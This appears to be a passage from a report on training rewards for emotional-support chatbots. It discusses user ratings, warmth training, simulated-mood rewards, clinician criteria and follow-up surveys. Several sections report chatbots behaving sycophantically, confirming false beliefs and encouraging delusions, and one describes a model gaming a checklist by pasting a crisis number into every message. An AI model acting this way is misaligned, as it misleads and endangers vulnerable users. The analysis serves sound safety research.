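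OpenAI's mistake is the closest real example of the danger, since the ratings came from users and the product reached the public. However, the evidence is the company's own account. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

Training chatbots to write more warmly may make them less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to write more warmly and then tested them on questions with checkable answers. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the problem.

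A loss of accuracy would be dangerous for a sad user who needs the right emergency number. But the researchers trained on warm examples instead of rewarding high ratings, so their experiment can't show that ratings cause the same loss. Companies also train for accuracy, which might prevent it.

Some developers have trained chatbots by rewarding them for improving a simulated user's mood. *RLVER* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in conversations with simulated people, each run by another language model that reported a mood score as the conversation went on. Better moods earned the small model a higher reward. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and it kept most of its ability in mathematics and coding. However, the test also used simulated people who reported their moods, so it closely resembled the training. Real people may react differently,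 and a conversation can improve someone's mood but still leave them in danger.

Higher scores also came with a fault in two smaller examples, the repetitive model that Zhan and colleagues trained and the TalkLife supporters who saw their own empathy scores. The researchers noticed the faults because they had measured something besides the score.

Most of these results come from models from 2025 or earlier. Leading models have since become much less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions in simulated conversations, so developers can evidently reduce sycophancy.

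### Criteria written by clinicians

Developers can ask clinicians to list what a good reply must do, such as ask about safety when someone hints at suicide, instead of asking raters which reply they prefer. A person or another model then checks each reply against these criteria, and developers can use the result as a reward in training or as a test. This gives a reply credit for asking about safety, which a lay rater may overlook.

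For its October 2025 update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health professionals, who helped it define desirable behaviour, wrote ideal answers and rated replies. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated tests, 91% of the new version's replies showed the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and published the result, so these figures mainly show that the model learned to behave as OpenAI wanted.

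The criteria can only be as good as experts' agreement about them, and experts disagree even about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user. A list of criteria is also a proxy, which a model can learn to satisfy mechanically. A model that adds a crisis line's number to every message will meet a criterion that asks for the number, even when the user has just said the line was busy. Tests such as VERA-MH have a similar weakness, since a company that trained a model on one would soon learn less from its results.

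### Asking recipients later

A company could ask users a week later whether the conversation had helped and whether they had spoken to anyone since. Their answers would be closer to what matters than a stranger's same-day rating. Quartz describes an analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, in which the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment would work. That bond develops over many sessions, so a reward based on single replies would not measure it.

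The main weakness is that many texters don't answer. Only 19% answered the survey that Althoff and colleagues used, even though it came right after the conversation. Fewer would probably answer a week later, and people who had come to harm might be the least likely to. A model trained on the answers received could learn to suit people who would have recovered anyway.

Later reports also give little information about which part of a conversation helped. If someone exchanged 40 messages with a chatbot and felt better a week later, the cause might be the third message, the thirtieth, or a phone call from their sister. Identifying the cause would take a great many conversations, and companies would need people's consent to follow up with them after a crisis. Recipients can also be flattered. Someone who now talks to the chatbot every night may report that it helps a lot, even as they see less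 of their friends.

### Combining the signals

Developers can combine several signals so that a model can't do well by raising only one. Zhan and colleagues had some success rewarding their model for varying its tactics as well as for the quality of its support. But developers still have to decide how much each signal counts, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that adding a signal that rewards what users like can weaken one that protects them.

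The two invented replies to the divorced parent, discussed earlier, show how much depends on the weights. The table converts their compassion ratings, and the number of recommended practices that each began, to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Compassion | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting reply | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Protocol reply | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If w is the weight on compassion and 1 − w the weight on practices, the comforting reply scores 0.25w higher on compassion and 0.4(1 − w) lower on practices. The two replies tie when w is about 0.62, and training would favour the one that asks about suicide only if w were lower than that. A developer who gave compassion about two thirds of the weight would therefore train the chatbot not to ask about suicide.

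No single weighting of warmth against safety will suit every conversation. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses of empathic AI call for different sets of abilities. A complaint about a manager, for example, needs less safety assessment than a message from someone who may be at risk. Developers could instead make safety a condition, so that a reply to someone at risk gets no credit for warmth unless it meets the clinicians' criteria. The system would then have to recognise who is at risk, often from a hint such as "I can't do another year of this".
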